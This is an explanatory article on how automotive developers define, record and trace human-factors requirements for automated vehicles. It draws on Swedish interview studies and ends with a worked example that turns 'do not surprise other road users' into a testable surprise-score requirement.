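# Human-factors requirements for automated vehicles: defining, capturing and tracing them in development

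## What is a human-factors requirement, and how are automated vehicles developed?

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle in which hardware and software do some or all of the driving. Engineers build it from requirements, which are written statements of what the vehicle must do or how well it must do it. Many requirements come from physics, law, cost or the limits of sensors. A human-factors requirement exists mainly because of how people perceive, understand, tolerate or react to the vehicle. *Requirements Strategy for Managing Human Factors in Automated Vehicle Development* (Muhammad, Knauss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example that a vehicle should move towards the edge of its lane when it detects an oncoming truck. A car in the middle of the lane would normally clear the truck too, but the people inside feel better with more room.

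### Human factors, requirements and verification

Human factors is a field of research that studies human abilities and limits, and how people interact with technical systems. Some of these abilities are physical, such as reaching a control while driving, and others are mental or social, such as attention and trust. Designers use the findings to shape products. Outsiders often misread the name as meaning a list of factors to tick off.

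People in the car industry use the term loosely too. Muhammad, Knauss and Bärgman (2023), in *Human factors in developing automated vehicles*, interviewed ten practitioners from Swedish automotive companies and two academic specialists. One human-factors expert described the job as developing an automated driving function so safely that, after a crash, people would say the car had behaved reasonably. An engineer described it as learning what users prefer, such as comfort or speed. The researchers adapted an established definition from the field's main journal to vehicle development. In their version, the field aims to give developers "fundamental knowledge about human capabilities and limitations" at every stage of the design cycle, so that the finished vehicle meets its quality objectives, including safety, comfort, pleasure and looks.

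(The wording varies a little. Muhammad (2025), in *Bridging Worlds*, a doctoral thesis that collects the group's studies, has "life cycle" for "design cycle". Little hangs on this, because the group counts putting the vehicle to use as part of the cycle anyway.)

Under this definition, the purpose of human factors is to supply engineers with knowledge, so even a good experiment fails that purpose if its findings never reach them. The definition comes from one research group, based at Chalmers University of Technology and the University of Gothenburg, which has also produced much of the evidence on how car companies handle human-factors requirements, mostly from small samples. Others agree at least on the scope of the field. The U.S. Department of Transportation lists trust, attention, interfaces and all road users outside the vehicle among its research topics. In a policy statement, the Human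 Factors and Ergonomics Society (2022) called for design criteria, ready before deployment, that account for human capabilities and limitations.

In the standard engineering sense, which the Gothenburg group adopts, a requirement is a condition or capability that a user needs, or that a system must have to satisfy a contract, standard or specification. Engineers commonly sort requirements into functional requirements (what the system does), quality requirements (how well it does it) and constraints (limits on acceptable solutions). Verification means checking that the finished product meets its requirements, by test, simulation, measurement or analysis. A requirement is verifiable if it is written so that a stated method can show whether the product meets it.

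Muhammad's thesis gives a functional requirement and a matching human-factors requirement for lane-departure warnings. The functional requirement is that the vehicle must alert the driver when it detects a lane departure. A test driver can check this by steering across the line. The human-factors requirement is that the warning be clear and precise, that the driver recognise it at once, and that the system keep false or excessive warnings to a minimum so as to preserve trust. A test engineer cannot check this until somebody specifies how clear the warning must be, which drivers must recognise it, within how many tenths of a second, and how many false alarms a driver can hear in a month before ignoring a real one. Those answers have to come from studies of people.

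### Who has to watch the road

What can be required of a person in an automated vehicle depends on whether that person is still driving. Driver assistance helps a human who is driving, while an automated driving system (ADS) performs the whole driving task for as long as it is switched on. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the usual reference, defines six levels. Level 0 is no driving automation, Levels 1 and 2 are driver support, and Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving.

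The levels describe the role the design gives to the human, whatever the human actually does. A driver who stops looking at the road while adaptive cruise control holds the speed is negligent but is still the driver. UN Regulation No. 171, on driver control assistance systems, applies the same principle. Under it, drivers always remain responsible and must permanently monitor both their surroundings and the system. At Level 3 the person may leave the driving to the ADS but has to take over when prompted. At Level 4 the ADS does not rely on a person to take over, provided the vehicle stays within the conditions its designers have specified.

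Both sorts of vehicle are on the road in 2026. *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* (Božović, 2026) uses Waymo's cars to illustrate Level 4. Walford (2026) reports in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* that Mercedes-Benz is bringing a "point-to-point" system to selected Californian cities from December. The system is driver assistance, although its name may suggest otherwise, and the driver has to keep watching.

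Assistance therefore raises a problem of vigilance, because an ordinary person may not be able to keep supervising a machine that rarely needs it. At Level 3 the harder problem is the handover. Guidance from the University of York describes its "time budget" as the time between the onset of an event and the crash that would follow if nobody acted. Level 4 relieves the occupant of both burdens, but pedestrians still have to guess what the car will do. The 12 human-factors researchers interviewed in 2015 for *A human factors perspective on automated driving* (2017) wanted research to concentrate on how automated vehicles interact with human drivers and vulnerable road users. They also thought that any vehicle up to Level 4 should keep its driver informed of what it can do and whether it is doing it.

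People in cars have trouble telling assistance from automation, even though the formal definitions separate them sharply. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, point out that some Level 2 systems now let drivers take their hands off the wheel, and may even start a lane change themselves, which makes them hard for a user to tell from Level 3. They cite a survey from before the first Level 3 car reached the European market, in which 92% of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car. In January 2026 a UN working party endorsed rules that let assistance systems do more, which ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) describes as an opening for "Level 2++" technology. According to the session record on GlobalAutoRegs, Norway's representative expressed a reservation, fearing that hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres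 might bring assistance too close to automated driving. If that fear is right, ensuring that drivers always know whether they or the system is driving becomes a demanding human-factors requirement in its own right.

### Four functions and the people they affect

Human factors in a car include more than the human-machine interface (HMI), which is all the displays, sounds, controls and signals through which the vehicle and a person exchange information. In their 2024 paper on requirements strategy, Muhammad and colleagues deliberately chose four functions that engineers usually treat as technology rather than interface design. Most of the human-factors requirements for these functions concern how the vehicle moves.

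In lane keeping, for example, a car can stay between the lines and still make its passengers feel sick by constantly making small corrections, or make them tense by holding the exact centre of the lane while a lorry passes close by. How strictly the car keeps to the centre affects whether people trust and accept the system, and its position can also make drivers alongside uncomfortable. Lane keeping therefore needs requirements for smooth, predictable movement and for safety when other vehicles come close.

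When an automated vehicle changes lanes, the surrounding traffic also has to anticipate what it will do. Engineers can't directly program a lane change to be "predictable" or "comfortable", because those words describe people's impressions, but they can program when the turn signal starts and the shape of the path across the line. User studies can show which timings and paths people find predictable, and the team can then write those values down as ordinary functional requirements. More generally, a team makes a human-factors requirement usable by specifying something physical that the human reaction depends on. The finished requirement may therefore look like any other line in the specification and not mention the people it was written for.

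Human-factors requirements can conflict, as collision avoidance shows. A system that brakes early prevents more crashes, but it also brakes more often when the driver sees no need for it. These nuisance interventions, as the paper calls them, reduce users' trust in the system. One way to ease the conflict is to time interventions using the driver's comfort zone boundary, roughly the point at which a driver would begin to feel uneasy about a situation. An intervention beyond that point is less likely to seem unnecessary. Automatic emergency braking falls outside the SAE levels because it acts only for a moment and does not change the driver's role, but this does not make its human-factors requirements any easier.

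Driver monitoring, the last of the four, is closest to the traditional picture. With assistance, the system checks for inattention and distraction. With an ADS that may hand back control, it assesses whether the driver is ready to take over. The requirements here do concern information, namely how and when to warn drivers or ask them to take the wheel. They must allow for large differences between drivers, and drivers will not accept annoying warnings for long.

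According to the same paper, HMI design typically includes human-factors experts, while agile teams without such experts usually develop functions like these four.

### From the specification to the backlog

For most of its history, the car industry planned projects with long lead times and a fixed series of stages, each ending in a formal decision. Engineers often draw this process as a V. Down the left side, they break the requirements for the whole vehicle into requirements for systems and then for components. Up the right side, they assemble the parts and test each level against its requirements. The process fits the industry's division of labour well, because the manufacturer that owns the brand specifies the vehicle, breaks the specification down, and uses it to order components from suppliers.

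Human-factors research belonged at the beginning of such a process. Muhammad, Knauss and colleagues (2024) explain in *Managing Human Factors in Automated Vehicle Development* that it would have been part of pre-development and contributed to a specification written in advance. For example, if researchers had found how abruptly a car can change lanes before passengers object, they would have put a limit in the specification. Every later team would have seen it there, including teams that had never spoken to a human-factors expert. But if the finding was wrong or the product changed, the correction came late and was expensive.

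In agile development, self-managing teams work in short cycles called sprints, typically two to four weeks long, and settle much of the detail as they go. The team, classically six to eight developers, draws its work from a backlog, an ordered list of remaining work, and the product owner decides what the team takes on next. Many backlog items are user stories, one-sentence descriptions of a need in the form "as a commuter, I want the car to park itself so that I save time". The details that a specification would once have fixed come from continual conversation with the product owner or customer, and from large sets of tests, automated where possible.

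Car makers adopted agile methods mainly to respond to changing requirements and bring features to market sooner. Few have abandoned plan-driven engineering entirely. Muhammad, Knauss and Bärgman describe some companies that add agile methods to plan-driven engineering and others that switch completely. In either case, a vehicle needs far more than one team. To work at this scale, the industry most often uses the Scaled Agile Framework, which groups teams into larger units ("release trains") and user stories into longer-term goals ("epics").

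Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2021) observed in *Requirement Engineering Challenges for AI-intense Systems Development* that teams that reject comprehensive up-front specifications can no longer rely on them for human-factors constraints. The limit on abrupt lane changes now has to come from the backlog or from someone on the team who knows about it. If the product owner has never heard of it, the team may well build a lane change that passes every test but that passengers dislike. In some of the Swedish companies, interface specialists write user stories with product owners, although practitioners report that this reaches only part of the work. However, an agile team that shows its product to users every few weeks can act on their feedback much sooner than a team bound to a plan.

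### Three levels of requirement

Under either process, engineers have to turn a high-level requirement for the whole vehicle into instructions that a programmer can carry out. They do this through decomposition, which means breaking the requirement into more detailed ones that together should satisfy it. Companies use one to five levels of requirements and name them differently. Muhammad's thesis uses three because suppliers have to comply with two standards with similar levels. ISO 26262 is the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, and Automotive SPICE (ASPICE) is a scheme for assessing how well a company runs its development processes.

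| Level | What it states | Example | In ASPICE | In ISO 26262 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature requirement | What the customer gets, and how the feature interacts with people and surroundings | The vehicle keeps its lane by itself in various driving conditions | Stakeholder requirements | Part of the feature requirements |
| System requirement | How the system will behave, once engineers have chosen a technical solution | Cameras and sensors detect the lane markers, and the system adjusts the steering in real time | System requirements | System-level safety requirements and technical safety concept |
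| Software requirement | What an individual component must do | The steering control unit adjusts the steering angle within 200 milliseconds | Software requirements | Software design phases, with detailed safety requirements for components |

The thesis offers this mapping only as a rough guide. The mapping fits ASPICE better than ISO 26262, which deals only with safety. A comfort requirement, for example, clearly belongs in the ASPICE column but may have no place in the ISO 26262 column.

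The example is ordinary engineering and mentions no people. Even here, the word "should" in the definition of decomposition matters, because passing all the lower-level tests proves that the feature works only if the breakdown left nothing out. The steering unit can respond within 200 milliseconds and the cameras can see every marker, but the car may still drift wide on a sharp bend because nobody wrote a requirement about bends. It is much harder to know whether anything is missing when the requirement is something like "passengers feel safe".

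This explains the interest in traceability, the ability to follow a requirement through recorded links to its source, its more detailed versions, the design and the tests. The links have to run both ways. Suppose the 200-millisecond limit came from a study of how late a steering correction can arrive before drivers grab the wheel. If a later study puts the figure at 150, an engineer has to be able to trace the research to every piece of software that depends on the old number. Another engineer, considering raising the limit to 300 because the processor is overloaded, has to be able to trace it back to the study of drivers.

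## What do people who build automated vehicles say goes wrong?

People who develop automated vehicles in Sweden say that three steps often go wrong: running studies of drivers, recording the results, and getting them to the teams that need them. Unless all three happen, an engineer can't trace a requirement such as a 200-millisecond limit back to a study. Most of the published detail comes from one set of interviews. Muhammad and colleagues used it first for a journal paper, *Human factors in developing automated vehicles*, about how agile work and human factors affect each other, and then for a conference paper, *Managing Human Factors in Automated Vehicle Development*, about current practices and problems. Both appeared in 2023. Because the papers share their data, agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

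### Ten interviews

The researchers spoke to ten people at five companies: four at Volvo Cars, two at Volvo Trucks, two at the software developer Zenuity, and one each at the suppliers Veoneer and Autoliv. Five were human-factors experts, four were engineers and one was both. Eight had more than ten years of experience. The researchers added two academics for the journal paper, who helped mainly with defining the field.

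Each interview lasted 60 to 80 minutes and followed a guide of nine open questions. Muhammad explains in the thesis, which reprints the journal paper, that the researchers did not record the conversations, because an interviewee might mention an employer's failings. One researcher took notes, showed them to the interviewee during the conversation, and removed or reworded anything sensitive. Using thematic analysis, a standard method, the team then labelled passages in the notes, grouped the labels into themes, and revised the themes until all the authors agreed.

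The notes average 1,325 words, a small part of what people say in an hour, so the exact wording of the quotations and who said them may not be reliable. In the conference paper, one human-factors expert says both that agile teams are responsible for their own topic and that the company lacks human-factors people. In the journal paper, an engineer makes the first remark and the expert makes only the second. This apparent mix-up does not affect the finding.

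The interview questions also shaped the answers. Muhammad, Knauss and Bärgman (2020) planned in their interview guide to ask what was missing from engineering practice and what the main challenges were in conveying requirements. People asked for challenges will usually name some, so the interviews can show what kinds of problem practitioners recognise, but not how common or serious those problems are. The researchers also write that the strong emphasis on agile methods surprised them. This emphasis is a little less surprising because their guide already included a question about agile development, and an overlapping group described the same obstacle in *Requirement Engineering Challenges for AI-intense Systems Development* in 2021.

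### How knowledge about people reaches engineers

The interviewees knew of no single way to derive a human-factors requirement, and only a few could describe in any detail how their company did it. Some used statistics on driver behaviour, and some built prototypes and watched people use them. Suppliers took specifications from the car maker. For a new function, a company might send researchers out with test drivers or hold a "clinic", where members of the public try out a car. One specialist had a long list of known requirements for driver interfaces, but still had to work out which ones applied to the function being developed.

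Teams also passed this knowledge on informally. Agile teams relied on regular meetings and conversation instead of the documents used in plan-driven projects. They supplemented these with whatever tool was available, such as Jira (software for tracking a team's tasks), a requirements database or PowerPoint. One engineer thought a quick Skype call was enough if the expert and the engineer already knew each other, but otherwise they had to wait until a project brought them together. A specialist described the job as "a lot of walking" around the company's premises. This can work well as long as the right people stay, but it leaves their successors few written records and gives engineers nothing to trace.

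Most interviewees said that human-factors experts and the developers of automated driving functions had little or no direct contact. One expert could reach the developers only through their group leader. Interface work was the main exception, but even there some companies had no human-factors expert and left the work to the designers. For the rest of the vehicle, several interviewees could not name anyone clearly responsible for human factors.

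Drivers' complaints suggest that this gap could matter. In *Disuse of advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS)*, a 2025 interview study, drivers said they switch assistance off because they find the systems aggressive, don't trust them to detect things, and dislike a driving style that differs from their own. Roadworks and crowds of pedestrians made these problems worse. Most of the complaints are about how the car drives, which is where the Swedish interviewees reported the least human-factors expertise. Nobody has traced the complaints to how particular companies staffed their teams, so the connection is only suggestive.

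The interviewees also said they lost lessons between projects because their companies had no agreed way to store them and find them again. While discussing this problem, a human-factors expert gave an example of a high-level requirement: "Anything that the vehicle does should not surprise other road users". The expert added that the company was not yet very good at managing requirements like this one. They are hard to manage because lane keeping, lane changes and braking can all surprise a cyclist, and a different team may be building each of them. If the braking team learns what cyclists expect, it has no obvious place to record the finding where the lane-change team would look.

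### Where agile work and human factors fit and where they clash

In the journal paper, Muhammad and colleagues set out which features of agile work help human factors and which get in the way. Agile work and human factors are most alike in their idea of quality. Software engineers distinguish internal quality, such as whether the code is easy to maintain, from external quality, which is whether the product does what its requirements state. Agile teams and human-factors experts both also care about quality in use, which is whether the product works for real people in real conditions. Agile teams can check this at their regular demonstrations.

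The interviewees mostly welcomed agile methods. One human-factors expert said going back to fixed stages would not be the solution. Another liked being able to see the stories every team was working on. An engineer thought better testing would bring further gains, provided the team could include a human-factors expert.

That condition is hard to meet. Agile teams have to find out for themselves what they need to know. A software team can measure how fast a processor responds, but it cannot so easily find out whether a warning makes sense to people of different ages, cultures and levels of experience. The colleagues who attend its demonstrations are unlikely to be a representative sample. Human-factors experts answer such questions with experiments, which take longer than most sprints.

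Team autonomy also makes it harder to keep the whole vehicle consistent. One specialist said that a team works on a small task for a short time and drops it once the task leaves the backlog. If the teams decided everything, nobody would settle whether the car as a whole should use knobs or touch screens. Consistency matters more with automation, because drivers have to understand what each function can and cannot do, and many never read the manual.

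Agile teams also dislike paperwork, and some treat requirements and studies as by-products and delete them once the code works. The code preserves the decision but not the reason for it, so a later team that wants to change, say, the timing of a turn signal has to repeat the study or guess.

Agile methods are probably not the whole explanation. When Kyriakidis and co-authors interviewed 12 human-factors researchers in 2015, they already noticed a mismatch between what the researchers called for and how quickly the technology was moving.

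### The workshop

To check their conclusions, the researchers presented them at a workshop in Sweden to 28 people from car makers, suppliers, research institutes and universities, none of whom had taken part in the interviews. The participants rated each finding on a five-point scale from strong agreement to strong disagreement.

Most of those who answered agreed with most of the findings. For example, 12 of 15 agreed that human variability is an important consideration. Nobody disagreed with the finding about the role of iterative work, although five people were neutral. Much of the case for compatibility depends on quality in use, but only 54% agreed with the finding about it, and two people strongly disagreed.

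The researchers also asked for ratings of ten recommendations they had drawn from the interviews. One, suggested by an engineer, was to give agile teams questions to answer instead of requirements to meet. Of the ten people who rated it, three agreed, three disagreed and four were neutral. The recommendations about human-factors experts would have them coach teams and write checklists more than run studies themselves. Every engineer rated these highly, but two human-factors experts rated them very low. The sample is very small, but a company that wants to change the experts' role should probably consult them first.

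Only 7 to 16 of the 28 participants rated each item. All seven who rated a recommendation to record how design decisions relate to human factors agreed with it, but the other 21 may have disagreed or had no opinion. Participants had also received a description of the findings in advance and had just heard the researchers explain them, which may have made them more likely to agree. The workshop does show that the findings seemed plausible to other people in the same national industry. But like the interviews, it recorded opinions about development and did not compare the resulting vehicles.

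### What other companies report

The most useful outside check is *User-centred design for type approval of AD(A)S* (2022), a study for the Dutch infrastructure ministry. De Goede, Jansen and van Grondelle interviewed six carmakers and one truck maker, based in four European countries, to find out whether the authorities that approve vehicles could audit how a manufacturer takes account of drivers during design. The companies are anonymous, so one of them could be Swedish.

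Most of the manufacturers that de Goede and colleagues heard from did not turn vague human-factors guidelines into testable criteria, and one said so outright. Another described a gap in the handover from research to the department that prepares new models. A third manufacturer had spent ten years learning how to design good warnings, but its developers changed every two years or so, and new ones either did what they thought best or had to be told what the company already knew. At two manufacturers, engineers had already settled how a system would behave before the interface designers began. A driver can be satisfied with a system without noticing that it's unsafe, but the manufacturers talked much more about customers than about drivers, and de Goede and colleagues concluded that customer satisfaction was getting more attention than human factors in general.

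The Dutch findings differ from the Swedish ones on two points. Most of the manufacturers in the Dutch study described direct communication between departments, and all of them gave examples of testing with users. The difference may be partly due to who took part. Four of the ten Swedish interviewees did not work for a vehicle maker, and one engineer said that their company seldom had access to users and depended on the vehicle maker to say what users needed. The setting may also matter. The manufacturers were talking to people who might recommend auditing them, so they had a reason to present their methods favourably, whereas the Swedish researchers had asked about challenges. Contact between specialists and developers probably varies from company to company, and difficulty making guidelines testable is probably more general.

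Newer, preliminary results from the German manufacturer Daimler Truck support the second part of that reading. *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability* (2026) concerns requirements for a system to make its behaviour understandable to people, which overlap with human-factors requirements but are not the same. In think-aloud sessions, practitioners ran into requirements that were vague, impossible to measure and hard to trace, and that mixed levels of detail.

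Small samples are normal in this field. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of how several companies test automated driving, draws on interviews with nine practitioners, seven of them found through existing contacts. The researchers recruited nobody through appeals on LinkedIn and X or by asking interviewees to suggest others. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 31 industrial designers, but about interfaces that respond to emotion, and interface designers may be easier to find. Muhammad and colleagues themselves later interviewed 13 professionals across the global car industry. None of these studies puts the original questions to a new, larger group, so the Swedish findings still lack a proper replication.

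### Too few experts, missing models or the wrong mindset?

The interviewees disagreed about the underlying cause, and each explanation calls for a different remedy.

Several interviewees blamed a shortage of human-factors experts. One company had tried to place an interface expert in every team but did not have enough of them. Another interviewee warned that experts in a shared pool are easy to overlook, and wanted them to belong to the release trains where the work happens. If the shortage is the cause, companies should hire and train more specialists and think carefully about where to put them, which is the easiest remedy for a manager to fund.

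A safety engineer thought the problem was more basic and said that "a framework is missing". The engineer was not sure what people meant by human-factors requirements, and said that the models of human behaviour were not completely in place. A framework here is an agreed way to define such requirements, record them and feed them into development. A model is a description of behaviour precise enough to calculate with. If this is the problem, another expert can help a team run studies but cannot supply answers that nobody has yet. The team would then need new research, much of it from outside the company.

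This engineer was the least experienced of the ten, but the journal paper contains a comparison that supports the point. One interviewee found it fairly easy to convey human-factors knowledge to engineers and another found it very hard. The first was talking about monitoring drivers, for which models, checklists and design principles already exist. The second was talking about monitoring cyclists, for which they do not. Experience elsewhere fits this too. According to *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), social scientists inside engineering laboratories have often struggled to turn what they observe into formal models that a vehicle can use. Those laboratories did have experts, and the difficulty remained. (The same researchers still influenced the design of Nissan's automated vehicles, so a missing model need not make an expert useless.)

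Others blamed the mindset of engineering companies. One human-factors expert complained that such companies would rather bring in a user-experience engineer than change how they think. Another said that some engineers seem to see human factors as "putting nice wallpaper on the wall". A third had seen people spend three person-years on things they never tried out on anyone, then say there had been no time. On this view, new experts and frameworks will achieve little until managers and engineers want to use them, and the remedy is slow cultural change. Muhammad and colleagues lean towards this view and call a culture that values human-factors knowledge key.

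Engineers' attitudes may be to blame, but the evidence for this explanation is the hardest to assess. The strongest complaints about engineers came from human-factors experts, and an engineer who ignores advice may have a bad attitude or may have received advice too vague to build to. Bad attitudes also can't explain why driver monitoring was easier to discuss than cyclists, unless engineers care less about cyclists.

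The right remedy probably differs between functions. The manufacturer with ten years of research on warnings already had the knowledge and mainly needed a way to keep new developers aware of it. A team told not to surprise cyclists has a harder problem, because somebody first has to find out what surprises cyclists.

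## How can "do not surprise other road users" become a requirement that can be tested?

Engineers can give a manoeuvre a surprise score by comparing what the vehicle did with a forecast of what it was likely to do. The formulas are simple, and researchers at Waymo have applied them to recorded traffic. To turn the score into a testable requirement, a team also has to choose whose surprise counts, in which situations, and how much to allow. The team needs data from people to make most of these choices. There is still very little evidence that manoeuvres with high scores surprise the drivers, cyclists and pedestrians nearby.

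### What the requirement has to specify

No test could settle whether a vehicle meets the requirement as the human-factors expert in the Swedish interviews worded it.

The term "other road users" is too broad to test. When an automated car stops for a pedestrian at a crossing, the pedestrian may have hoped it would, while the driver behind did not expect it. They see different sides of the car and know different things. A team therefore has to specify which road user must not be surprised, and probably needs separate requirements for pedestrians, cyclists and drivers.

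The requirement also has to name the situation and the behaviour. Hard braking is surprising on an empty road but fairly normal when a ball rolls out from between parked cars. Lane changes and late turn signals can also surprise people, as can inaction, such as staying put after the light turns green.

The team must also choose how to measure surprise. Researchers can ask people whether they were surprised, watch for sudden braking or swerving, or calculate surprise from a forecast, and the results won't always agree. A driver with plenty of room may be surprised by the car in front without needing to react, so a test based only on swerving would miss it. The team then needs to set a limit on how much surprise is acceptable, because human drivers surprise each other every day and every vehicle would fail a literal ban.

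The word "surprise" may not be quite right. *Beyond Overt Reactions* (2026), a study of how people respond to unexpected behaviour from systems inside an automated vehicle, separates surprise from confusion. Both follow something unexpected, but surprise is short because the reason soon becomes clear, whereas confusion has no obvious reason. The study concerned occupants, but the distinction seems just as useful for people outside the car. If a car brakes hard and the driver behind then sees a dog run out from in front of it, the driver understands at once. If nothing appears, the driver doesn't know why the car stopped or whether it will do so again. People who ask for "no surprises" may mind the unexplained stop much more, but a score calculated at the moment of braking would be the same for both stops.

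### Surprise and danger

Low surprise is neither necessary nor sufficient for safe driving. A car should make an emergency stop for a child who runs into the road, even though it will probably surprise the driver behind. A car that always follows half a second behind the vehicle in front is easy to predict but dangerous.

*Measuring Surprise in the Wild*, a Waymo paper by Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström (2023), suggests counting an event as a near miss, or conflict, only if it involves both closeness and surprise. Safety researchers usually look for such events by measuring closeness, for example the time until two vehicles would collide if neither changed course. But people often get close to each other on purpose, as when a cyclist cuts behind a moving car, so also requiring surprise should produce fewer false alarms.

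A requirement not to surprise other road users therefore needs to rank below avoiding collisions and include an exception for braking that prevents harm. The exception should cover only braking for hazards that the people judging the test later confirm were real, even though the car can't know this when it brakes. If it covered braking for any hazard the system detected, a car that mistook a plastic bag for a child and stopped abruptly would pass, and the requirement wouldn't protect the driver behind from the system's mistakes.

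A car can also avoid much of the conflict by acting earlier. If it slows gently when it first detects a pedestrian near the kerb, the driver behind gets a warning, and the car may not need to brake hard.

### Surprise as a number

To calculate surprise, start with what an observer expects, written as probabilities. Surprisal, the simplest measure, depends only on the probability p(x) that the observer gave to the event x that then happened:

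surprisal = −log p(x)

With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. An event that is certain to happen scores 0 bits, and each halving of the probability adds 1 bit, so an event with a probability of one in four scores 2 bits.

Bayesian surprise measures how much an observation changes the observer's beliefs. If p(x) is the probability of some future x before the observation y, and p(x | y) is its probability afterwards, then

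Bayesian surprise = Σ p(x | y) log [p(x | y) / p(x)]

where the sum runs over all the possible futures. This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the later beliefs from the earlier ones. It is zero if the observation changes nothing.

The two measures can differ a great deal. Any exact position a car takes was very unlikely in advance, so surprisal can be high at any moment, but most positions don't change what the driver behind expects to happen next.

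Bayesian surprise can miss rare but important events once a system has accumulated a lot of data. *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) describes such a system as "stubborn", because a single new observation hardly shifts its beliefs. This is mainly a problem for beliefs about how the world works in general. It matters less for beliefs about where a particular car will be in two seconds, because those start afresh in each situation.

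### How Waymo's researchers measured it

Researchers had mostly measured surprise in laboratories. Measuring it on a real road requires probabilities for where vehicles will be. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues took these from a machine-learning model trained on real traffic to predict future positions. The model uses lane layout, stop lines, traffic lights and the recent movements of nearby road users. For each vehicle it produces several possible paths, each with a probability. Around every point on a path it places an oval of likely positions, and the ovals grow as the forecast reaches further ahead. Combining the ovals for one moment gives a single probability distribution over the vehicle's position.

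The researchers then have to choose the forecast's age, which they call the history window. With a one-second window, they compare a car's current position with the forecast made one second earlier. Measures that compare two forecasts also need a lookahead, which is how far beyond the present both forecasts reach.

The researchers found two practical faults in surprisal. One is that even the most likely outcome gets a score. Suppose a driver gives the car ahead a 50% chance of carrying on, a 40% chance of slowing gently and a 10% chance of braking hard. If the car carries on, surprisal is 1 bit, although this is what the driver most expected. The researchers cite a 2004 experiment in which the most expected event did not surprise people at all.

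The other fault appears when the forecast concerns position, which varies continuously. To calculate a probability, the researchers have to divide the road into bins, and the score depends on the size of the bins. Going from one-metre to one-centimetre bins makes each probability about 100 times smaller and adds about 6.6 bits to every score. A limit of five bits would therefore be meaningless unless the requirement also stated the bin size.

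Their replacement, Residual Information, compares the event with the most likely alternative:

Residual Information = log [p(most likely outcome) / p(x)]

In the example above, carrying on scores zero and braking hard scores log₂(0.5/0.1), or 2.3 bits. Because the formula uses a ratio, the bin size cancels out as the bins shrink.

Bayesian surprise has a different problem on the road. The score is rarely zero, even when events only confirm what the observer expected, because new information nearly always makes a forecast more precise. The researchers give the example of a car on the highway with its turn signal on. The car may be about to change lanes, or the driver may have forgotten to switch the signal off. If the driver behind thinks these equally likely, seeing the lane change raises its probability from 50% to 100% and produces 1 bit of Bayesian surprise, even though either outcome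 would have been unremarkable.

The researchers' second new measure, Antithesis, leaves such cases out. It uses the same sum as Bayesian surprise but includes only outcomes that meet two conditions: the old forecast made them less likely than average (log p(x) was below its expected value), and the new observation has made them more likely. The lane change then scores zero. The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, and the researchers accept that others could define it differently. If a forecast has only two outcomes, at 60% and 40%, the 40% outcome counts as unexpected and scores 1.3 bits when it happens, though few drivers would call it a surprise.

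Comparing forecasts can detect a manoeuvre sooner than comparing positions can. A car that has just begun to brake hard has barely changed its position, but its predicted position a few seconds later has changed a lot.

The researchers tried all four measures on two events recorded by Waymo vehicles. In one, a car suddenly cut in front of the vehicle on its left. In the other, a car turning right stopped abruptly and forced the vehicle behind it to respond. Antithesis peaked in both events and was at zero more often than Bayesian surprise, as the researchers had hoped. The problem with surprisal's floor was clear, especially in the braking event.

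The results also depended on the settings. Shorter history windows gave lower peaks, and longer ones made the peaks start earlier. A lookahead of 0.2 seconds gave the highest peak in one event and the lowest in the other. A threshold that works with one pair of settings may fail with another, so a requirement has to specify both settings.

Two hand-picked events show that the method can work, but not how often it fails. The researchers had already judged both manoeuvres surprising, and they did not ask the drivers involved. Other road users made both manoeuvres, so the paper does not show how surprising Waymo's own driving is, although it proposes using the measures to evaluate automated vehicles. It also does not resolve how to filter out irrelevant surprises, such as a car stopping unexpectedly on a parallel road.

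Later work compared a related measure with human judgements. In *Surprise Potential as a Measure of Interactivity in Driving Scenarios*, Ding, Veer and colleagues (2025) altered recorded scenes, for example by removing a car or changing its recent path, and calculated how far this shifted the forecasts for other road users. They measured the shift in three ways: the straight-line distance between predicted positions, KL divergence, and Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the least effort needed to move one set of predictions onto the other. They then asked people to choose between pairs of scenes and trained a model on the answers to rank the remaining scenes. Their best measure, which used Wasserstein distance, had a correlation of more than 0.82 with that model.

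This is encouraging, but the preferences were about how interactive a scene was, and the comparison was with a model of people's answers. Ding and colleagues say they measure the potential for surprise because genuine surprise is rare in driving data. Their method should help a team find scenes worth testing in, but it can't be used to determine whether a car surprised anyone.

Another use of surprise may be more relevant to setting a threshold. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) simulates a driver whose surprise builds up as a conflict develops, leading to evasive action. If real drivers work like this, a team could base its threshold on when people react, which is easier to observe than how surprised they feel.

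### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, a driver is following an automated car along a city street. On a clear road, the driver gives hard braking a probability of 0.01, so its surprisal is 6.6 bits if it happens. When a pedestrian is standing at the kerb, the driver gives it a probability of 0.10, so the same braking has a surprisal of 3.3 bits. Surprisal works well enough here because "brakes hard" is a category, so there are no bins to choose.

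A team might turn this into the following requirement. When the automated driving system is on a dry urban road with another vehicle one to two seconds behind, it shall not brake hard with a surprisal above 5 bits more often than once per 10,000 km, except to avoid a real hazard. The table shows the details and where each would have to come from.

| Part of the requirement | Invented value | What would justify it |
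|---|---|---|
| Observer | The driver of the following car | The team's choice |
| Scenario class | Dry urban road, 50 km/h limit, following car one to two seconds behind | The team's choice, based on where the vehicle will operate |
| Behaviour | Braking harder than 4 m/s² | Human data on how hard a car must brake before the driver behind has trouble responding |
| Forecast model | A fixed version, looking one second ahead and using only what the following driver could see | Human data on whether its probabilities match drivers' expectations |
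| Threshold | 5 bits, a probability of about 1 in 32 | Human data on the score at which drivers report surprise or react late |
| Permitted rate | Once per 10,000 km in the scenario class | Data on how often human drivers exceed the threshold, and on what people will tolerate |
| Exception | Braking for a hazard that reviewers confirm was real | A safety decision |

With these values, hard braking on the clear road counts against the vehicle, but hard braking near the pedestrian does not, even if the pedestrian never moves. A team that also wants to limit unnecessary braking needs a separate requirement, because this one covers only surprise.

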